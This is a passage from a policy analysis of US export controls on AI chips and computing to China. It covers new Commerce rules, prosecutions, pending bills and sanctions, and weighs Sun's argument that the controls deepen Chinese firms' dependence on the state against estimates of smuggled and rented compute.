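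The new rule also tightens the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires manufacturers to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. Some foreign designers now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to have an AI chip manufactured abroad under another description. The new rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on AI model weights. That rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025, was never enforced. The Bureau is accepting comments on all these changes until 19 January 2027 and may still revise them.

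### Criminal prosecution

Smuggling chips is a crime under the Export Control Reform Act, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Middlemen bear most of that risk and can be expected to charge more because of it. A Chinese laboratory that buys smuggled chips then pays a higher price, even if its own staff are never tried in an American court.

Sun cites two large cases. Operation Gatekeeper broke up a $160 million smuggling network in December 2025, and in March 2026 the Justice Department announced a prosecution involving $2.5 billion of chips. He accepts that each prosecution makes other smugglers reconsider their risks. The amounts show that smuggling was a substantial business, but not what share of it prosecutors caught. Prosecution also has little effect on people who never leave China, and none on a firm that trains its model on Chinese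 chips or licenses a model legally.

### The bills before Congress

Congress is close to writing several of these controls into statute. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that he had not previously signalled support for them. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

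*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December and that the House could vote within days. None of the measures was law at that point.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. These chips are one generation newer than the H200. The act would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. The administration can now permit or refuse these exports by changing its licensing policy.

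The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. The version that a House committee passed in March would give Commerce a year to require some means of checking whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Commerce could choose periodic audits, or location checks in which a chip responds to a signal. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, points out that the owner of smuggled chips could move them before an audit unless the inspectors came at random or with very short notice.

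The MATCH Act would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the version in the defence bill was softer than the original. That version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy.

The defence bill would also direct Commerce to require a licence for remote access to AI chips. This could strengthen the legal basis for the November rule, since BIS long held that the export rules did not cover computing services. Like the other measures, it acts on inputs, so a Chinese firm that still built a good model could sell it on the same terms as before.

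### Sanctions and the limit of American law

Blocking sanctions rest on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can freeze a foreign company's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. Khawam proposes these sanctions as one of the penalties for distillation.

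Sun argues that neither ECRA nor IEEPA can affect the incentives he describes. ECRA controls goods going to particular users, and IEEPA blocks dealings with particular companies. No American statute can cancel Hangzhou's compute vouchers or rewrite the Chinese registration rules. He calls this "a gap in jurisdiction", which better enforcement would not close.

He is right about subsidies, but his description of both laws as "transaction-specific" understates what blocking does. A blocked company loses access to American suppliers, customers, investors and banks, however it acquired its models. Foreign banks that need access to dollars often refuse to deal with it as well. Blocking is therefore partly a demand-side measure, because it reduces what the company can earn from a model it already has.

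The invented firm from earlier shows the difference. Its model was worth 500 million yuan and cost 300 million to train on Chinese chips, for a payoff of 200 million. Suppose 200 million of the model's value came from foreign customers and investors who would leave if Washington blocked the firm. Blocking it would reduce the model's value to 300 million and the payoff to zero, even if every Chinese subsidy remained in place.

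MiniMax would be particularly exposed, since most of its revenue comes from outside mainland China. It would probably keep some of that revenue, because some foreign customers could still pay through banks that do not use dollars. Losing investors might hurt more than losing revenue. Z.ai relies on selling shares in Hong Kong to fund its research, and international banks and funds are important in that market. DeepSeek is less exposed to this risk, because a state-backed fund that takes instructions from Beijing has little reason to sell when Washington objects.

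IEEPA also has an exemption for "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they stopped the first Trump administration from restricting TikTok. A Chinese developer could argue that the weights of an open model also qualify. Even where blocking works, it lowers the value of capability only for the companies on the list. If MiniMax lost its foreign customers, Moonshot could compete for them and would have a stronger reason to improve its own models. To weaken the incentive across the industry, Washington would have to block most of the leading developers or make the threat of blocking credible to all of them.

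There is therefore a jurisdictional gap, but it is narrower than Sun suggests. American law does not reach the Chinese state's subsidies, contracts and investments, or sales within China. It partly reaches foreign sales and foreign capital, though of the instruments considered here, only blocking sanctions act on them directly.

| Instrument | Input restricted | Cost raised for a Chinese firm | Routes left open |
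|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls (ECRA) | Advanced foreign AI chips | Price of computing | Chinese chips, existing stocks, licensed sales, more efficient training |
| Memory controls (ECRA) | High-bandwidth memory | Price and supply of Chinese AI chips | Chinese memory, existing stocks |
| Equipment controls (ECRA) | Advanced chipmaking machines | Cost of making each Chinese chip | Older machines and upgrades to them |
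| Entity List (ECRA) | Controlled American items for named firms | Replacing American hardware and software | Unlisted subsidiaries, foreign customers and investors |
| November 2026 rule (ECRA) | Rented foreign computing, chips sent to five countries | Price and availability of remote access | Rentals below the threshold, recommender systems, licensed rentals |
| Prosecution (ECRA) | Smuggled chips | Smugglers' markup | Any legal purchase, middlemen beyond the reach of US courts |
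| Blocking sanctions (IEEPA) | Dealings with Americans, including finance | Lost sales and dearer capital, as well as lost inputs | Chinese customers, state investment, payments outside the dollar system |

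## Can restricting supply strengthen the incentive to acquire capability?

Sun argues that if Washington makes chips more expensive for Chinese firms, those firms will have more reason to seek AI capability. The usual expectation is that they will acquire less of it. A simple model of one firm's choice can produce either result, and helps show what must be true for Sun's argument to hold.

### One firm's choice

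Suppose a firm can train a frontier model, train a follower model that is some months behind, or build a product on another company's free model. It picks the option with the largest payoff. In this invented example, a frontier model is worth 100 to the firm and costs 60, a follower is worth 60 and costs 30, and a product built on a free model is worth 25 and costs 5.

| Option | At first | After a control raises all costs by half | After the state also pays 15 for training |
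|---|---|---|---|
| Train at the frontier | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 90 = 10 | 115 − 90 = 25 |
| Follow behind | 60 − 30 = 30 | 60 − 45 = 15 | 75 − 45 = 30 |
| Build on a free model | 25 − 5 = 20 | 25 − 7.5 = 17.5 | 25 − 7.5 = 17.5 |

The firm initially trains a frontier model. After the control, the free model gives the best payoff, so the firm stops training, even though a frontier model would still be worth 100 to it. When the state offers 15 for training either a frontier model or a follower, the firm resumes training but chooses the follower. If the state kept paying 15 for a follower, it would have to offer more than 20 for a frontier model to get the firm to train one again.

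A demand curve shows how much of something buyers want at each price. When the control makes computing more expensive and the firm buys less of it, the firm moves along the curve, because it would still buy the old amount at the old price. The state's payment shifts the curve, because the firm now buys more computing than it otherwise would at the same price. Sun claims that an American restriction first moves firms along the curve and then, through the Chinese state, shifts the curve outwards.

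In the example, the firm leaves the frontier once costs rise by a third and stops training altogether once they rise by 40 percent. With the state's payment in place, costs would have to double before it stopped training. A control can therefore cost firms money for years without changing their behavior, then change it abruptly when tightened slightly further.

The state doesn't have to make up the whole loss to keep the firm training. After the control, a payment of 3 would make following slightly better than using a free model. But the payment counts as an effect of the control only if Beijing made it because of the control. If Beijing would have paid the 15 anyway, the control only raised costs, which weakened the incentive to train.

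### When rank matters

The values in that example are fixed, but in a price war like China's, a model's value depends heavily on whether a competitor has a better one. Suppose, in another invented example, that two firms compete, and the one with the better model earns 80 while the other earns 30. Pushing hard costs 30 and coasting costs 10. If both make the same effort, each has an even chance of winning and expects to earn 55 before costs.

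If both firms coast, each can expect a payoff of 45. But each does better by pushing, whatever the other does. If the other firm coasts, pushing raises the payoff from 45 to 50, and if the other firm pushes, it raises the payoff from 20 to 25. So both push and expect 25 each, though both would be better off if they coasted. If a control raises all costs by 20 percent, both still push, and each expects 19. The control makes them poorer without slowing them down, because it raises their costs equally and doesn't change the prize for beating the other firm. In this example, they stop pushing once costs have risen by more than 25 percent.

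*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on race models that economists first developed to study competition for patents. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites versions by Harris and Vickers in which firms can see one another's progress and those that fall behind lose the incentive to keep up. A control that burdens one firm much more than its competitors, as an Entity List designation might, could therefore push that firm out of the race, even if an equal burden on every firm would not have stopped the race.

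The effect of export controls also depends on a firm's competitors. A firm that sells mainly in China competes mostly with other Chinese firms, which face similar shortages. MiniMax sells mostly abroad, against American companies that can buy the chips it can't, so the same controls lower its chance of winning.

A restriction can raise the value of capability without any help from the state if it drives out weaker developers, because the price war then eases and the survivors can charge more. Sun does not make this argument, although it would support his conclusion.

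### Scarcity and invention

Firms can also respond to a shortage by inventing ways to use less of the scarce input. In 1932 the economist John Hicks called a change in the relative prices of inputs "itself a spur to invention", particularly invention that saves on whatever has become expensive. Economists now study this as directed technical change. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) recounts the standard historical examples. The spinning jenny spread quickly in eighteenth-century Britain, where wages were high, and slowly in France and India, where it saved less money. H. J. Habakkuk similarly attributed America's rapid mechanisation in the nineteenth century to its shortage of workers.

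But scarcity also makes firms less profitable, and it leaves fewer workers to use any new machine. Acemoglu shows that the result depends on whether better technology lowers or raises the value of one more unit of the scarce input. If Y is output, L is the amount of labour and θ is the level of technology, then:

∂²Y/∂L∂θ < 0: scarce labour encourages innovation

∂²Y/∂L∂θ > 0: scarce labour discourages innovation

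The expression on the left measures how an improvement in technology changes what an extra worker adds to output. A machine that does the worker's job lowers that amount, while a machine the worker operates may raise it.

This argument about labour can also be applied to chips. A better Huawei chip makes an additional Nvidia chip less valuable to a Chinese developer, so a shortage of Nvidia chips should encourage work on Huawei's. The effect on training methods that need fewer chips is less clear. Suppose each doubling of computing adds ten points to a model's test score. A method that halves the computing required then also adds ten points, whether the firm has 1,000 chips or 100,000, so a shortage doesn't make the method more valuable. The shortage may still lead the firm to do more of this research, because the firm can't spend the money on chips instead.

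A limited supply of chips seems to have pushed Chinese laboratories to concentrate on efficiency. Kyle Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a House committee in April that they do so "largely out of necessity". For example, many of their models use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text, which reduces the computing power needed to run them. American laboratories work on efficiency too, but they can also buy more chips.

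*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) distinguishes two opposing effects: a price effect, which favours inventions for scarce inputs, and a market size effect, which favours inventions for abundant inputs because more people will use them. The strength of each depends on how easily one input can replace another. A ban on Nvidia's chips strengthens both effects for Huawei, because it raises the price of Chinese chips and enlarges their market. But the market for a developer's model shrinks if the developer cannot get enough chips of any kind to serve its customers.

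A shortage could leave Chinese firms better off in the end if each firm's work on adapting to it also benefits the others. Without such spillovers, Acemoglu finds that a shortage in a fully competitive economy can't help firms by pushing them into slightly different technology, because they were already using whatever gave them the most output after costs. But when one firm adapts its software to Huawei's chips, others can reuse the work, so each firm has too little reason to go first. A ban that forces everyone to adapt at once could bring about an investment that no single firm would have made. This is probably the best economic argument that the controls will backfire, and it doesn't require firms to care about politics.

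The evidence from earlier American controls is mixed. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 rule on exports to China with possible military uses, comparing the restricted goods with goods that narrowly escaped the rule. Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods increased their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patenting by 41.3 percent. Their patenting also rose on unrelated topics, which suggests that they did more than copy what they could no longer buy.

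Studies of the Entity List give less support to the idea that restriction produces innovation. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* estimates that listings raised firms' research spending relative to their size by 16.58 percent in the following year, partly through government subsidies, but had little or even negative effect on what the research produced. By contrast, Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending in data from 2015 to 2022. Neither study suggests that listing a firm is likely to improve its technology.

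### The feedback loop

Sun's argument goes beyond substitution, because he thinks the shortage changes the relationship between firms and the Chinese state. It runs as follows:

1. American controls reduce the supply of advanced foreign chips.
2. Chinese firms come to depend more on domestic computing, which the state subsidises and helps to distribute.
3. That dependence gives them a stronger reason to align with the state's priorities.
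4. Aligned firms seek capability by every available route, including distillation of American models, so that they can reach the performance levels that bring more state support.
5. Distillation leads Washington to tighten the controls, and the sequence begins again.

The middle of the argument comes from Sun's Proactive Elite Alignment Theory, which he developed to explain when Chinese technology firms act on the state's wishes before anyone orders them to. Sun distinguishes this alignment, in which firms anticipate the state's priorities to gain rewards, from compliance, in which they follow rules to avoid penalties.

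The theory has four variables. *Central strategic signalling* is how clearly Beijing states its priorities. For example, eight ministries jointly issued guidelines on AI in manufacturing in January 2026. *Municipal competition* is the competition among cities to attract favoured firms. Sun compares it to the pandemic, when local officials went far beyond Beijing's initial requirements. *Resource dependence* is a firm's reliance on inputs the state controls or subsidises. *Organisational capacity* is a firm's ability to act on what it anticipates, for instance by quickly rebuilding its software around subsidised chips.

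Sun considers all four variables active in Chinese AI. He says the controls mainly affect resource dependence, and push it in the opposite direction from the one Washington intended. Every Chinese developer is exposed to the signalling and the competition, so looking at the industry as a whole won't show which variable is responsible. Finding out requires comparing firms that depend on the state to different degrees, or periods when American policy was tighter and looser.

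The loop holds only while domestic computing is good enough to train competitive models. If the gap between Chinese and foreign chips became "unbridgeable", dependence would lead to "failure, not alignment". In May 2026 he judged that China had not reached this point, citing the analyst Lennart Heim's observation that training a frontier model takes only a fraction of the country's total compute.

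No one appears to have published a direct reply to Sun's article by early December. The closest thing to a reply is Lin's account of competition among Chinese AI firms, which came out four weeks after the article and doesn't mention Sun.

### Who creates the dependence?

American controls helped cause the compute shortage behind DeepSeek's turn to state-backed investors, which supports the first half of the loop. But Lin attributes that turn more to the shortage than to any wish to please the government, so his account supports Sun's second step and casts doubt on the third.

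Beijing also creates some of the dependence on Chinese chips. Lin reports that it now blocks Chinese companies from buying advanced American chips that they could otherwise legally acquire, to steer them towards Huawei. Those companies would still rely on Chinese chips even if Washington lifted all its controls.

Some of this might have happened without American export controls. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that self-sufficiency was Chinese policy long before the controls. It cites the national chip investment fund of 2014 and the "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015, whereas the American chip controls began to take shape only after 2019. Chan traces the effort back further, to the founding of China's largest chipmakers around the turn of the century. But he says the restrictions on Huawei under the first Trump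 administration and the controls of 2022 and 2023 put it into "high gear."

These accounts are compatible if Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry all along and the controls gave it customers. By Chan's figures, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, so nearly a decade of plans and subsidies had not persuaded developers to buy Chinese chips. Sun's argument is better supported than FDD's on this point, because an existing policy can become much more effective when a foreign government removes the competition.

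Sun quotes Chan's testimony as an example of the pattern his loop predicts. However, directed technical change predicts the same pattern without any political alignment, because firms gain more from making and buying domestic chips when foreign ones are scarce. Sun also writes that scarcity makes subsidised domestic computing more attractive "without any policy adjustment on the Chinese side". That is true, and it raises demand for Huawei's chips, but it doesn't follow that a better model has become more valuable to the firm that trains it.

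### Capability or obedience?

A firm that depends on the state has a reason to please it, but it can do so without training a better model. *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun, 2026) describes firms publicly endorsing the state's priorities, which takes much less effort. In March 2026, the founder of the security company 360 and the chief executive of Xiaomi submitted proposals to China's annual political meetings that closely matched the state's list of technological priorities. Nye and Sun treat such public declarations as a condition of continued access to subsidised computing and government contracts.

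Mueller, Wen and Wu (2025), in *Public Displays of Alignment*, measured how closely Chinese firms' statements echo the state's. Firms echo the state more after regulatory inspections, and those that do so most tend to be less profitable but perform better on political and social objectives. Mueller and colleagues interpret this as a bargain in which firms support the Party's interests and the Party refrains from seizing their assets. If they are right, echoing the state works partly as protection against seizure, which a firm can get without a frontier model. Their study covers Chinese firms in general, though, and AI developers may be able to offer the state more than supportive statements.

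Sun's two articles are also in tension. In Lawfare, Sun says the subsidy system doesn't allocate computing by political loyalty and doesn't need to, because the lower price of domestic computing is enough. Two months earlier, Nye and Sun wrote that firms secure better resources by demonstrating conformity. If the lower price is enough, a firm "aligns" simply by choosing the cheaper supplier, and the political part of the theory explains little. The theory explains more if firms conform to get better resources, but the behavior it explains is then obedience.

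Nye and Sun argue that for these firms "alignment is the primary objective; profit follows", but their own cases can also be explained by the pursuit of profit. Within days of a meeting between Xi Jinping and technology executives in February 2025, Alibaba announced a plan to invest 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. By that September its cloud revenue was growing 34 percent a year, and managers said they couldn't install servers fast enough to meet orders. Although Nye and Sun attribute much of the demand to government and state-affiliated customers, a company interested only in profit might well have made the same investment.

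DeepSeek does not fit the loop well because its parent, High-Flyer, acquired its computing power before the October 2022 controls and the voucher programmes that Sun describes. High-Flyer spent 200 million yuan on computing in 2019 and another billion in 2021, and ended up with roughly 10,000 advanced chips. Nye and Sun suggest that the fund also had a political motive, since regulators and the public were turning against algorithmic trading. If so, politics is part of the reason DeepSeek exists, but the pressure came from inside China and was unrelated to a chip shortage.

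Z.ai is a better example. After its Entity Listing in January 2025, the company trained one model entirely on Huawei's chips and software, and then GLM-5 on 100,000 Huawei chips. Nye and Sun stress that no directive required this. But the listing had restricted its choice of chips, so it is hard to tell how much Z.ai was anticipating Beijing's wishes and how much it was using what it could get.

### Do state rewards depend on capability?

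Dependence on the state will make firms want better models only if the state gives more to firms with better models. Sun refers to "performance benchmarks that unlock further state resources" but doesn't identify any. The vouchers mostly repay a share of spending, regardless of how good the resulting model is. At 6 billion yuan for computing, Shanghai's programme is far larger than those Sun describes, but Nye and Sun report that it favours particular fields, including robotics and brain-computer interfaces. A firm with a mediocre model in a favoured field might qualify more easily than one with an excellent general-purpose model.

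Nye and Sun acknowledge that firms chasing official favour may waste capital, a related danger that Chinese state-affiliated theorists have also raised. If that happens, greater dependence on the state could even draw money and researchers away from frontier AI.

The state does reward capability in less formal ways. DeepSeek's founder appeared at a forum held by Premier Li Qiang in January 2025, around the time the company's V3 and R1 models made it famous, and state media praised the company for reducing dependence on hardware. The state-backed National AI Fund later sought to lead DeepSeek's funding round. Any Chinese founder could conclude that a strong model brings official favour. This is better evidence for Sun's argument than the vouchers are, but it doesn't show that the controls increased the reward. If Nvidia's chips were freely available, Beijing might celebrate a world-class Chinese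 model just as warmly, or it might care less.

MiniMax's spending suggests that dependence on the state isn't what drives firms to seek advanced capability. If it were, the least dependent firms should want capability least. But MiniMax, which makes most of its sales abroad, spent far more on research than it earned in revenue. Its customers and investors evidently gave it enough reason to do so. One firm can't settle the question, though, and MiniMax might have spent even more with more state support.

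Sun considers the objection that firms distil American models because the models are easy to reach through an API, not for the subsidies. He leaves the question open because he thinks Washington will tighten its controls either way, and tighter controls will deepen firms' dependence on the state. But his loop also requires dependence to cause distillation. If firms distil only because access is easy, dependence isn't the cause, and more dependence need not lead to more distillation.

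Sun's other, stronger reply is that when Washington closes one route, demand "redirects" to another, such as an open or licensed model. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found behaviour that fits this. They counted "forks", copies of a software project that developers make to change it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks rose by an average of 0.143 for each Chinese-associated language-model project, against 0.012 for each American one. The difference was largest around export controls on advanced computing. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods for compressing models and running them on less hardware.

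Jin and colleagues describe this as an association, and new model releases may account for some of the activity. They suggest that restrictions raise the relative value of open models that firms can run themselves. The invented firm behaves the same way. The control reduced its payoff from a free model only from 20 to 17.5, but reduced its payoff from frontier training from 40 to 10. The control redirected the firm's demand, as Sun would expect, but the firm ended up with a product worth 25 instead of a model worth 100, which US officials might reasonably regard as a success.

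### Does Washington always tighten?

The last step of the loop assumes that Chinese progress leads to stricter American controls. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) describes a policy that swings between strict and lax because controls cost American companies billions of dollars in sales and those companies lobby against them. President Trump began his second term with new chip controls, then reversed course after months of pressure from Nvidia. In June 2026, his administration used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's newest models, then restored it 18 days later.

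The events of November fit Sun's account better. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December research note, places the new rule on remote access amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rented chips prompted the rule, rather than distillation, but Washington was still responding to a way Chinese firms had been acquiring capability.

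The swings also expose a problem in the theory. If scarcity strengthens the incentive, abundance should weaken it, and letting Nvidia sell the H200 in China should have made firms less dependent on the state and so less eager to align with it. Sun instead says that looser controls give Chinese firms better hardware and leave the subsidies intact. But if firms would stay dependent without the controls, something else must be sustaining that dependence, and the obvious candidate is Beijing's own pressure on them to avoid American chips. Sun could use this pressure to explain why relaxing the controls achieves so little, but he would then have to hold Washington less responsible for the loop.

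### What would refute the loop?

The condition about domestic computing makes Sun's argument difficult to test, because he gives no figure for how large a gap would be unbridgeable. He can say that the loop is working if firms keep training after the controls tighten, and that the gap has become unbridgeable if they stop.

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would widen the gap between the computing installed in the United States and that available to Chinese firms from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. By 2030, the gap could be seventeenfold if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or fivefold if it grows fast. These figures compare national totals, but a single developer needs only enough computing for its own models.

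Who sets the standard also matters. Sun says that models must meet "market or state benchmarks", and these could diverge. Beijing can lower a state benchmark when chips are short, while a software company in California will use a better model. The incentive could therefore break down for MiniMax well before it does for a firm that sells to Chinese government offices.

A fair test would decide in advance which firms have enough computing to compete, then compare those firms. If the loop is real, the firms that rely most on state-backed computing should increase their spending on frontier models after the controls tighten, relative to those that rely on it least. The state should also start paying more for strong models than it had already planned. If neither happens, the loop doesn't explain why firms seek capability.

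The November rule has started such a test. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Tencent said that month that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028. On their own, these delays look like movement along the demand curve, since the companies want as much computing as before but can't get it. If state funds provide support in 2027 and Tencent spends more on frontier training than it had planned before the rule, that will be strong evidence for Sun's argument. If the state only helps Tencent buy Huawei's chips, ordinary substitution will explain the result.

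## What have chip and computing controls done to Chinese developers?

The controls have left Chinese developers with less computing power than they want. It is harder to say how much this has hurt their models, because they have bought banned chips from smugglers, legally rented others abroad, and in a few cases trained excellent models anyway.

### The gap in computing power

The United States has 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and China has about 10 percent, including chips it makes itself, according to October 2026 figures in *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI. The figures are based on customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The gap is growing, and the United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), a Taiwanese news report on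 the figures titled *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number. If those chips provide 10 percent of the world's AI compute, the average chip in China is a little over half as powerful as the world average. Export rules that ban chips above a performance limit would produce this pattern.

The controls can't explain the whole gap, though, because American companies also spend far more. Worldwide investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, while Alibaba's latest quarterly capital spending works out to about $30 billion a year. Alibaba might spend more if it could buy better chips, but it would still be far behind.

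Epoch's shares also depend on where a chip is, so a chip in Malaysia that Alibaba rents doesn't count as Chinese. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counts chips rented abroad as well as legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production. Its total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.) A second ChinaTalk writer, who hadn't seen that result, estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need and also got about 2.8 million. The second writer admits that both estimates could still be wrong. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

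### What a banned chip costs

Smugglers' prices are the most direct evidence that the controls raise costs. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case, a dealer sold $50 million of chips for $103 million, and in another, $180 million of chips sold for $230 million. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million by November 2026.

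For the richest start-ups, the supply of compute is now a bigger problem than its price. Jing Yang, The Information's Asia bureau chief, says in an interview with Leong (2026), *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, that DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than they can spend on the compute available to them.

This weakens Sun's argument that the Chinese state can make up for what Washington takes away. The hypothetical firm described earlier resumed training when the state paid it 15, but only because it could buy computing with the money. A firm that can't find enough chips will use a subsidy to bid up the price of smuggled ones, or leave it unspent. To help such a firm, Beijing has to increase the supply of chips, but Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

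### The gap in models

The best Chinese models have stayed much closer to the frontier than one might expect from these computing figures. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. These figures predate Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model.

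The lag has probably shrunk since. From January 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek's own researchers put the gap at three to six months, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, as cited by the technology commentator Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

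Other measures make the gap look even smaller. Stanford's *2026 AI Index Report* found a difference of 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026). A percentage like this is hard to convert into months, particularly on tests that the best models have nearly mastered. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on an independent index a day after its announcement, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish.

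So the computing gap grew in 2026 while the gap in models stayed about the same or narrowed. This suggests that fewer chips don't lead to proportionally worse models. But it doesn't show that the controls had no effect, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a Senate committee in June that the controls are working. Feith (2026), *AI and the American Dream*, cites Chinese executives' complaints about chip shortages and the effort that Chinese firms put into smuggling. Both are good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese firms, but they don't show how many months the controls have added to the lag.

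### Smuggled chips

There is no official count of smuggled chips, so Epoch made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing or left legal supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It reduced this total to account for false allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that about three-quarters of smuggling goes unnoticed. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each handles.

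The blended estimate, published in April 2026, is that smuggling supplied 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of all the compute inside China. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000, about a fifth of the compute, to 1.6 million, more than half.

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the listed chips. In one, a $2.5 billion case announced in March 2026, the Justice Department charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. According to the indictment, $510 million of servers reached China, although Epoch reads other passages as implying that at least half of the total did. A company in Bangkok reportedly received the servers. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand has a few hundred.

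The other case is Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company whose dealings prompted the November rule. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in a late 2025 audit. Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, Epoch's list of allegedly smuggled chips shrinks by nearly 40 percent. But according to two people who know a Megaspeed executive, she helped arrange shipments that brought about 240,000 banned chips into China. Grunewald can't tell how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

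SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, gives a higher figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The firm first published this number in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), which notes that the number excludes the weaker chips Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. The number comes from a chip-tracking model that the firm sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it.

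Gigawatts can be roughly converted into chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At that ratio, SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. That is double Epoch's central estimate but within its range, and SemiAnalysis published its figure seven months later, when more chips could have arrived.

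Trade records are strong evidence that AI servers reach China indirectly, but they are a poor guide to how many. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Much of that difference could be innocent, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent first. The trade category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. However, some shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which is far too much for an ordinary server.

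Legal sales look much smaller. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips entered mainland China in the year after the US government allowed their sale in December 2025.

### Rented chips

Renting was the easier way around the controls because it was usually legal until November 2026. Parekh writes that it became the more popular route about a year earlier, after Washington cracked down on smuggling. The crackdown clearly changed what firms did, because it made smuggling riskier and they turned to renting instead.

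Cloud companies don't say how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a wide range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range is implausible if ChinaTalk is right that all of China's AI workloads need about 2.8 million. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

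Some firms depended on rentals much more than that. Parekh reports that the vast majority of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips came through data centres outside China, and that these chips were vital to training Kimi K3. Moonshot may have used restricted chips inside China too. Chinese financing documents, which Moonshot disputes, describe it renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor that had bought them from the subsidiary of an online liquor seller.

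For a time, Chinese firms may have been able to buy the best chips outright, as long as they kept them abroad. Feith says that when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it apparently also stopped enforcing an older ban on sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS did not issue guidance against such sales until 31 May 2026.

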